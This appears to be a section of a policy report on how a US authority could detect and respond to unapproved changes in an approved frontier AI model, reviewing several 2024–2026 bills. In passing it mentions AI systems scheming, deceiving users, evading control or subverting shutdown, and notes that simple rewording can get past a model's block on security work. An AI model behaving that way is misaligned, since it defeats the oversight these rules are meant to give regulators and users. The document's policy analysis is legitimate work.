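Inspectors can miss changes that a company deliberately hides, so employees are the most likely source of evidence. An engineer may know that customers get a different version from the one shown to the authority, or that an investor has quietly taken control. But if only a few people know, an anonymous report is easy to trace. Former employees supplied much of the evidence in the off-label drug cases, helped by a US law that gives whistleblowers 15–30% of the money the government recovers from fraud against it. An AI authority would probably need to offer its own rewards, because a secret update to M may not cost the government any money.

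### Six responses

Once the authority knows that M has drifted, it can choose from six responses, starting with the mildest.

**Correction** means undoing the change. If M's browser runs overnight without supervision, the developer switches it off. The developer can often restore a hosted model to its approved version within days, but this doesn't help if users discover that the approved version already had a dangerous ability.

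**Added conditions** allow a change to remain in place under new terms. The authority might accept M's five updates but require a dangerous-capability test before the sixth, along with a monthly count of the requests M's filters screened.

**Limits on users or uses** keep M available to people who need it and can use it safely. Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a good precedent. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare brain infection. The FDA allowed sales to resume in 2006 through a programme that registers and monitors every patient.

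**Suspension** takes the model out of service while the facts are unclear. The authority must be able to act on incomplete evidence, as the emergency orders in the pending FRONTIER Act would allow, so a suspension should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the authority can justify it to a court. If there is a written baseline, the authority can also specify in the order what the developer must restore, which was missing from the export-control order of June 2026.

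**Revocation** ends the approval, and the developer has to apply again. It is appropriate when the developer has concealed a change, refused an inspection, or can't make M safe.

**Penalties** can accompany any of the other five. A fine should exceed what the developer gained from the change, and be heaviest for false statements. Fines risk punishing the most careful companies, since Anthropic could disclose the false tip only because it had kept and searched its logs. The penalty for failing to keep records should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the incident those records would have revealed, and prompt self-reporting should reduce the fine.

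The authority should be free to skip steps. If M is helping someone attack a power grid, officials can't spend a month trying added conditions first.

### Why revocation fails on released weights

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so if the authority revokes M's approval and the developer complies, every customer of the hosted service loses access at once. Stolen or licensed copies may remain in use.

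Once M's weights are public, the authority can order the developer to remove its download page and large hosting companies to stop offering the model. This would make M less convenient to find and use, but it would not reach copies on private machines or in countries that ignore the order. *API-TAIL* examined only two released models through a single online marketplace and still covered more than 30 services offering them. Releasing a safer version also fails, because the people most likely to misuse M will not install it.

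Publicly releasing a model's weights makes unapproved changes by hosts easier to detect, because anyone with the weights can check whether a host is serving the unmodified model, but it also makes those changes much harder to stop.

The authority therefore has to rely on its decision to permit release, rather than on any later response. Suppose an undiscovered flaw in M causes the same amount of harm each month. On a hosted model, the authority finds the flaw and stops the harm after three months. Released copies remain useful to attackers for three years, so the total harm is 12 times as great. To keep the expected harm equal, the authority would have to be confident that a model it releases is 12 times less likely to have such a flaw than one it allows to be hosted. The true ratio could be lower, since defences improve and attackers lose interest in old models, or higher if attackers improve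 the copies.

One sensible precaution is to require a period of hosted use, perhaps a year, before the developer releases a model's weights. During that time users will discover some abilities that reviewers missed, while the developer can still withdraw the model. This delays the benefits of release, including independent research and freedom from dependence on one company, though vetted researchers could have the weights earlier on secure machines. A year without incident can't rule out a flaw that appears only after someone retrains the model, so the authority would still need tests of deliberately altered versions.

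### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Shutting down a hosted model is technically easy but may hurt its users. It might endanger the hospital's patients and leave thousands of software firms unable to fix their own products. Officials who know this may hesitate to revoke an approval even when they should.

Staged withdrawal reduces the harm by removing the dangerous functions first and the dependent users last. Suppose the authority revokes M's approval on 1 March because M can find serious flaws in banking software. It could set this timetable:

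- **1 March:** The developer blocks security work, switches off the browser and accepts no new customers.
- **8 March:** Customers who can easily move to another model lose access.
- **31 March:** Most businesses lose access. The hospital keeps a restricted version and runs its replacement alongside it.
- **30 May:** The developer shuts down the last service and keeps one sealed copy of the weights for investigators.

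This works only if the developer can separate the dangerous uses from the ordinary ones. If a simple rewording gets past the block on security work, everyone who still has access could pose a risk, and the authority may have to cut the timetable to a few days or keep only the hospital connected. An extension also gives the developer more income from a model that has lost its approval, so the authority might let it recover its costs but not make a profit.

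The authority can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for a withdrawal plan before it approves M, as bank regulators require large banks to plan for their own failure. The plan would name the customers, such as hospitals, that could not cope with a sudden shutdown, and give an alternative for each, such as an older approved version or a rival's model. The developer should update the plan whenever another such customer signs up, and rehearse it once a year by moving some of these customers to their alternatives for a day.

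## US proposals and practice that require permission before release

An authority can insist on a withdrawal plan only if it has the power to refuse approval. No US statute gives any authority that power over frontier models, but researchers have published designs for such an authority since 2023, and members of both parties have introduced bills. In 2026 the Trump administration also began to decide, in practice, who could use certain new models. Most of these efforts focus on release and are vague about later changes.

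### Designs borrowed from aircraft, drugs and reactors

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for licences on a forward-looking definition of a frontier model. A general-purpose model counts if it *could* have severely dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what the model can do. A model also counts if someone could fine-tune it to be severely dangerous in one narrow field. They want developers to repeat the risk assessment after release when significant new information about the model's abilities emerges. That would cover the discovery of an existing ability in an unchanged model, although the developer would still judge what is significant. They acknowledge that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulation.

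Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a full procedure based on the way the FAA certifies aircraft designs. It applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large computation threshold:

1. Before training, the company applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model, the timetable and how the company expects the model's abilities to grow, and officials verify the safety and security measures.
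2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, and instructions for the safety and security measures that must continue after release.

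These documents would make an unusually good baseline. The forecast is especially useful because a model that exceeds it deserves a closer look, even if nobody can identify the change responsible. Salvador also wants regulation to start early in development and continue after release, and lists unapproved use inside the company as a major enforcement problem.

Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful because there had been only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, but the FAA had certified the aircraft's design. The FAA classifies design changes as minor or major, and requires a new certificate if a change is so extensive that it would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft. Otherwise, a manufacturer can keep adding versions to an old certificate. The FAA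 approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to one first issued in 1967. An AI authority that copied this procedure would need a stricter rule on when an updated Model M becomes a new model.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, add nuclear power to the list of possible models, since a reactor's owner needs permission both to build it and to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on later changes may be the most useful model for AI. The owner can alter a plant without asking the commission unless the change meets any of eight criteria, such as raising the likelihood of a known type of accident more than minimally or making a new type of accident possible. The owner keeps a written evaluation of changes made without permission and reports them at least every two years. Nobody can take over the licence, directly or by buying the company, without the commission's written consent.

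M's unsupervised browser would clearly fail the test about new types of accident, even if M's scores had not changed. But general-purpose models have no list of possible failures comparable to the one for reactors. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and the commission compares each change with that list.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval transfers easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that the product is hard to define, that many of the harms cannot be given reliable probabilities, that the risks may spread from place to place, and that many separate companies and people share the work of building and using a model. The first and last of these difficulties concern scope drift. An authority that cannot define the product it approved cannot tell when that product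 has changed, and the company that changes it may not be the one that applied for approval. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, but they think regulators could learn from lighter rules and better tests first. That is sensible as long as the lighter rules produce the records that an approval scheme would later need.

Drugs were not such a well-defined product at the start either, and American drug approval began in response to a dangerous modification of one that doctors trusted. Salvador recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which was already widely used against strep infections. The company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The active ingredient was unchanged, but the liquid also contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year,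 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

### A review office in the Commerce Department

Three bills show how differently Congress could approach the problem.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | S. 5493 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A new office in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
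| Training computation covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations |
| What the developer needs | A review before deployment | Participation in government testing | A charter, and approval before public deployment |
| Main check on gradual change | Total computation | The department's right to ask for information | A fixed list of banned traits |

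None of the three lets a developer choose between competing government reviewers, so they largely avoid licence shopping, but they handle updates much less well.

The earliest proposal is a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with four colleagues, including two Democrats and an independent. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an office to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

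The bill defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A company that fine-tunes M to match its house style would take on the duties of a frontier developer. A company that connects the unaltered M to a browser and a hospital's records probably would not, although tools can change what a model does far more than light fine-tuning. Changes to the weights, which the bill uses to assign responsibility, are a poor guide to risk.

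Its threshold counts the total computation used in training, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting one large training run into several small ones. But a small amount of fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold. A model trained with 9.95×10^25 operations is not covered. If a customer's fine-tuning adds 1%, the total rises to about 1.005×10^26, and the customer becomes the developer of a covered model, even though the original company was free to release its version without review.

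Under the bill, to "deploy" a model means to release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's custody. A rival that bought M's weights could not receive them until the office had reviewed the model, but an investor could buy the whole company without triggering a review, because the weights would stay in the developer's custody. The developer's own use of M would not count as deployment.

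The definition is less clear about updates. If each new version counts as a separate deployment, all five of M's updates need a review. But the bill defines a covered model as a "type" of AI model, so a developer could argue that the five updates are all the same type and don't each need one.

Another definition covers a model only if users in the United States can access it. Read literally, it would let a US company sell the weights of a dangerous model exclusively abroad without a review, which Romney probably did not intend. A version approved for American customers might then be less dangerous than the one sold elsewhere.

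The U.S. Senate bill is better on staffing. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay. At least eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each lend it an employee for a year or more. An authority needs such staff to challenge a developer who calls a large update minor.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

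Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Nobody could deploy a covered system without taking part and handing over information on request, which could include the code, training data and weights. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

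The bill makes testing compulsory but sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperates fully would not need approval to release a model, even one that did badly in every test. The department would report to Congress on what a permanent oversight system should look like, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The right to ask for information may do more to control drift than a single approval decision. The department could request M's sixth update, run the old tests on it and compare the results with those of the first version. But it would have to know that the update existed and choose to ask for it. Holding copies of many companies' weights would also make the department an attractive target for thieves.

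The bill covers changes in behaviour as well as in ability. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, its definition of an adverse incident includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, significant erosion of civil liberties and scheming by the system, along with attempts at any of these. An update that made M deceive its users would qualify even if M's test scores did not change. The Energy Department could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. That protects developers from a sudden expansion of the rules, but the threshold could stay fixed for years while methods that use less compute produce equally capable models.

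A summary from the Office of Senator Blackburn describes an Energy Department programme of the same name in a later, much broader bill that also deals with children's safety online.

### A ban on what a model could become

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI (systems trained with 10^25 or more operations) until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would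 need a charter.

Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Combining a charter for the company with an approval for each model is a good idea, because regulators who review only the company or only the model can miss a change in the other, such as a new owner or new weights.

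The pause is harder to apply to models already in service. M is 30 times over the threshold, and its developer updates it regularly. If retraining M counts as advanced AI development, the developer could not retrain it to resist a new attack until the department had opened and written its rules. If retraining does not count, the developer could add abilities throughout the pause and call each addition an update. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that does not settle whether retraining counts.

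*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's introduction, defined superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Stan's account of the introduced text gives the definition without the quoted phrase. Including systems that could easily be modified to gain these abilities would address much of scope drift in advance.

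GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle-game results are good evidence for looking ahead in this way. Under a law that counted only what the model did on its own, regulators would have badly underestimated what it could do with outside researchers' software.

However, what counts as "easily" depends on who is making the change. A change that is easy for a rival laboratory may be impossible for a hobbyist, and one that is easy for someone with the model's weights may be impossible for a customer. A usable version would state the attacker's skill, money, time and access, much as OpenAI did when it tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if experts modified it. For example, the law could cover any ability that a skilled outside team could bring out in 30 days, for under $1 million, using published methods.

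Even then, the answer would change over time. Suppose M passes this test in 2026, and in 2028 somebody publishes a technique that makes the same result easy to achieve. M would immediately become illegal, although nobody had changed it. The law should therefore give the holder a fixed period after such a discovery to report it, or to restrict or withdraw M.

Anderljung and colleagues also judge models by what they could do, but only to decide which ones need scrutiny. If their definition covers a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on an assessment. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same mistake could make the model illegal and send somebody to prison.

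### Precursor traits and the critics' objections

The introduced bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and deployment includes use inside the company. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines such a characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

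Schlangen's main objection is that the ban would outlaw models that leading companies already run. One listed trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

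This objection is correct on the quoted wording, though it may not trouble the sponsors, who want to stop much of what those companies are doing. It is more serious for M, because a coding assistant can write training code for another model, so M may have had a banned trait on the day it was approved. If almost every capable model breaks the law, officials will have to decide which ones to pursue, and those decisions will set the limits in practice instead of the statute.

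Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but this part of the bill is easier to defend. If only deliberate violations counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing for the banned traits. Recklessness generally requires that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so someone honestly surprised by a trait should not go to prison. However, the maximum sentence is 20 years, which the Office of Senator Sanders compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A sentence that long may lead some engineers to avoid writing down their suspicions. A lower penalty for anyone who reports a trait promptly would make them less tempted to do so.

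According to Sanders and Casar, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. This is a strength because monitoring would not depend on the developer announcing a change. But developers often suppress an ability by training a model to refuse, and someone with the weights can usually undo that with little effort. The model would no longer exhibit the ability but could still "easily be modified" to exhibit it. The agency would have to decide whether suppression counts as removal. It probably should not count for any model whose weights might leak.

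With a fixed list of traits, the department would also compare each version with the same limit, so a developer could not exceed it through a series of small updates. The list partly covers transfers too, because a buyer who possesses a banned system, or an investor who funds one, would be breaking the law directly. The list could keep these advantages if the traits triggered a new review instead of being crimes, with a ban only for models that fail the review.

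The sponsors argue that self-regulation is inadequate. Sanders said it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. Casar told Roll Call that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Several current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

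Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republicans. Reason points out that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrow bill would need a definition that separates an AI system redesigning its successor from one that fixes a bug in the training code.

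### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft proposal that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

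A court hearing protects a company from an arbitrary order, and an emergency shutdown should have to meet a demanding standard. But the danger from gradual drift seldom becomes imminent at an identifiable moment. If M's developer releases five updates that each add a little hacking ability, the government would probably lose in court over each of the first four and might have to wait for an attack before it could win a case about the fifth. Unlicensed evaluators would make this worse, because the developer could look for one willing to call each update minor.

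### Release clearances in 2026

While these bills were pending, the executive branch started using its existing powers to control releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary review, disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to shut a model down for everyone.

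Officials then relaxed the restrictions in stages. The partial return of Mythos 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 both restricted who could use the model, so they worked like access tiers. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July, before it finalised its unpublished framework in August and agreed the accord on outside auditors in September.

The government has just shown that it can take a model off the market, so the review is not entirely voluntary. Critics are therefore right to call it a form of licensing, but it has hardly any rules on later changes. It is unclear whether the clearance of GPT-5.6 covered the model combined with any software that customers might attach.

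New versions raise the same difficulty. By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. A clearance that named only Fable 5 would not cover Fable 5.2, while one for the whole Fable family could cover models that officials had never seen. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which approach the government takes.

### Judging drift against secret terms

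When the terms are secret, almost nobody except the developer and the officials can detect drift, and even they can do so only if they wrote the terms down. Suppose officials clear M on the secret condition that a person supervises its browser. An engineer who sees the browser running unattended overnight doesn't know that this breaches a condition, so they have no reason to report it. The hospital can't ask for proof that the condition is being met. A court or congressional committee could obtain the file, but only after somebody has given it a reason to look.

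Only the developer and the officials know the terms, and both may prefer to overlook a breach. The developer wants to keep selling M, and officials who acted on a breach would have to admit that they cleared a model they could not control. Secrecy also makes it easy for officials to give one company lighter conditions than its rival.

Some secrecy is justified. If a developer knows the questions, it can train M to pass the test, and a detailed account of how M helped design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Companies also have trade secrets. The FDA publishes a drug's label and much of its own review but keeps manufacturing secrets confidential.

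An AI authority could split M's file in the same way. The public part would name the version, the holder, the permitted tools and access, the main safeguards, any conditions and the expiry date. It could also include the cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them. The test questions and the most sensitive results would stay in a confidential part that inspectors and courts could read. Customers and employees could use the public part to help notice drift.

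### Constitutional and statutory objections

A requirement to get permission before releasing software is open to challenge on free speech grounds. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal court held that the program's source code, the version people read and write, was speech. An appeals panel agreed but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before that panel decided, so the case is not binding precedent.

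Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use the model to create, but probably not its weights. Their prediction about weights seems reasonable because weights are lists of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, though no Supreme Court ruling settles the question. Even if some protection applies, they expect courts to uphold approval rules as an "administrative prior restraint", a permit system with safeguards against censorship. In 1965 the Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censors, who had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling.

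Those safeguards matter more if each change needs permission. A single review before release may be easy to defend in court, but a rule that makes every update of M wait for a review with no deadline restricts the developer repeatedly. Short deadlines and a category of changes that need no permission would therefore make a scheme easier to defend, and easier for developers to work under.

A government order against publishing AI research would face a much harder legal test. Mark and Scher call it a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This limits what any approval scheme can do about drift, because the authority may be able to control M but usually cannot stop a researcher from publishing a technique that makes M more capable. Under a law that bans models that can "easily be modified", the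 lawful publication of such a technique could make M illegal.

The statutory objection is that agencies cannot create a licence on their own. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think approval rules need new legislation. Existing export law gives officials more discretion, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but the exemption helps explain why export controls were such a convenient tool in June.

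A new statute would also have to be specific about later changes. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress required approval before "deployment" without saying whether that includes updates, a developer could argue that an update is not a deployment, and a court would decide the question without deferring to the agency. Congress can avoid this by defining which changes need a new decision, or by expressly authorizing the agency to define them.

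The agency must also be able to use such a power quickly. Mark and Scher consider the limits on agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because models may change faster than an agency can write rules. Congress could let the agency issue temporary rules that take effect at once and expire after a year unless the agency completes the normal rulemaking process. Temporary rules would suit details such as the list of tools that need a review, while the basic duty to seek approval would stay in the statute.

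A developer that holds an approval may have a right to notice and a hearing before the government takes it away. Mark and Scher expect this to cause few problems, but advise regulators to make clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If Model M's approval covers only the recorded baseline for two years, the developer has a claim to keep running that version but a much weaker claim to keep running an unreviewed update. If the approval instead covered "Model M" with no version or end date, the developer would have a better argument for keeping every later change in service until the hearing was over.

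## Change rules in the FRONTIER Act and US state laws

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let a developer release a frontier model without permission if it published the required documents, and officials could stop it only in an emergency. The bill's rules on later changes are still relevant because they are unusually detailed, and Congress could attach most of them to an approval scheme. They cover retraining, new features, the sale of a model and unexpected abilities.

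Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. The House sent it to two committees, and neither had acted by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill began as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 16 September the chairman of one of the committees said a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, probably this one, might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

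By then the sponsors will have to start again, because pending bills expire in early January 2027. Their prospects may be better in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim thinks strong AI legislation now looks much more likely (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 (2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The next version may differ from the July text, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford have already described a revised bill.

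The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the tier above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new and changed models; incident reports |
| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
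| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies and sparing start-ups. But a company's spending is only a rough guide to what its model can do. Model M's developer could easily spend less than $1 billion in three years, in which case it would have only the duties in the first row.

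### Later training and the 10^26 threshold

Section 2(12) counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the threshold. As with the 2024 Senate bill, a developer gains nothing by splitting its training into small pieces.

This clause works well for deciding which models to cover, but it has no effect once a model is above the threshold. M's training compute started at 3×10^26, so its developer could double it without triggering anything under the clause.

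Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme, raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. If the threshold rose to 5×10^26, the Act would no longer cover M, even if updates had made M far more capable than it was at release. Dropping such a model would be a mistake, because the official is supposed to keep dangerous models covered, but only Congress could fully reverse it.

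### The definition of a substantial modification

Whether M's developer has to report an update depends mostly on section 2(20), which defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature, and a rule limited to changes in the weights would cover none of them.

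The word "necessitates" makes the definition of a substantial modification partly circular. A developer that makes a substantial modification must publish a report that includes its risk assessments, but a modification is substantial only if it necessitates a risk assessment. The Act doesn't list which changes necessitate one, so a developer that sees no need for an assessment can conclude that it has nothing to report.

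A court could avoid the circularity by asking whether a careful expert would have wanted an assessment. The Under Secretary could also resolve it by issuing criteria for substantial modifications, which section 3(d) requires within 180 days of enactment. These might, for example, include any new ability to act on the internet unsupervised. Until the criteria are issued, developers would decide for themselves which modifications are substantial. They would keep a good deal of discretion afterwards, because section 4(a) requires each large developer to describe its own process for recognising a substantial modification. Smaller frontier developers must submit the same reports but don't have to write down any process.

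The focus on deployment leaves a second gap, which would be harder to fill through regulations. A model can become more capable while its developer deploys it exactly as before. Suppose M's developer retrains it and its score on a hacking test rises by 20 points, but customers reach the new version through the same page, on the same terms, with the same tools. One could call the extra ability a "feature", though that stretches the word.

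The Act also requires a developer to report on a "new" model, which might cover the retrained version of M. But the Act doesn't define "new", and M's developer would naturally call that version an update. The Under Secretary's criteria must stay within the statutory definition, and since *Loper Bright*, courts would not defer to an official who interpreted it too broadly.

Section 2(12) uses the same phrase when it counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". The phrase clearly refers to training there, but to deployment in section 2(20). Congress could fix most of these problems by defining a substantial modification as any change to a model, its safeguards or its deployment that could significantly raise catastrophic risk above the level in the last published assessment. This would cover retraining and the combined effect of small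 updates. It would also avoid a circular definition, because it refers to the risk itself instead of the need to assess it.

Even a well-drafted definition would not cover most of what could go wrong at the hospital. A catastrophic risk under the Act involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Dosing errors by M that killed 60 patients one at a time would not count as a catastrophic risk.

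### Reports on a changed model

Under section 4(d), the developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended use, restrictions on it, the changes, and the results of any risk assessment under the developer's framework. Nobody has to read the report before deployment, so M's developer could post it at noon and switch on the overnight browser a minute later.

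The report would be a reasonable starting baseline. Customers could compare M's stated use with what they see it doing, and the Act requires a machine-readable format to make checking easier. But the developer doesn't have to identify the exact weights, tools or permissions that the assessment covered. In a dispute two years later, officials might know M's intended use but be unable to prove which version the developer had tested.

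Section 4(b) covers safeguards separately. If a large developer significantly changes how its framework handles catastrophic risk, it must publish a justification within 30 days after the change. This may catch a decision to use a cheaper misuse filter, but customers could have the weaker filter for a month before anyone outside the company learns of it. As with drug warnings, a change that weakens a safeguard should face the stricter rule, and the developer should have to publish its justification before making the change.

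Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and each day counts separately. Knowingly false reports are also violations, although the Act protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty should be large enough to deter a company from skipping a report it knows it owes, but it will do less to deter one that has decided, sincerely or because it was convenient, that a change wasn't substantial.

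### Registration when a model changes hands

Section 4(k) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a permit, but the official has no power to refuse a complete statement or to reject a buyer. In the statement, the developer gives its name, offices, contacts and main owners. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, it lists everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so a dominant investor with 49% would not be listed.

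The developer must renew the statement every year, or by the date of any transfer of ownership of a frontier model or any material change to the information, if that comes sooner. This is better than the FCC's rule, which allows 30 days after closing for some changes, because the authority would learn of the sale no later than the day it happens. But the renewed statement lists only the developer's owners and contacts, and doesn't have to identify the model or the buyer. A company that sold only M's weights could file almost exactly the same statement as the year before. The Under Secretary may be able to change the form to ask for the model and the buyer, and should do so.

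The penalty for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day. A company that filed 30 days late would owe $300,000, which is 0.006% of a $5 billion sale. That is probably enough to keep a company from missing the deadline through carelessness, but not to deter one that wants to hide a buyer.

### Verification organizations chosen by the developer

A very large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess its risk management continuously. This duty would start a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. If the licensing rules take the full 180 days, the earliest start would be about 18 months after enactment.

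The developer must give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems, and the IVO reports at least every six months. If M's developer qualified and updated M every six weeks, four updates could come out between reports. Section 5(i) deals with this by requiring a supplemental report whenever new information, "emergent model capabilities" or material changes lead the IVO to decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This is the Act's best rule on drift. It applies even if a customer discovers an existing ability in an unchanged model, which section 2(20) would not cover.

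The timetable is fairly quick:

- **Day 0:** The IVO decides that its earlier finding is no longer valid.
- **Day 7:** It must have reported to the Under Secretary and the developer.
- **Day 14:** The developer must have told the IVO what it will do.
- **Day 21:** The IVO must have given its opinion of that response.
- **Day 28:** The developer must have sent the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

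These are the latest dates, and the model can stay in service throughout. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. An IVO that takes two months after the evidence arrives to reach it is therefore not late. The regulations should also set a deadline for reaching the conclusion.

The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable way to compare a useful model with a dangerous one, but it could allow a popular model to drift. If M gains ten times as many users, its benefits grow, and so does the risk allowed under the test. The people who bear the extra risk may not be the ones who benefit. Adding a fixed ceiling on risk would prevent this drift.

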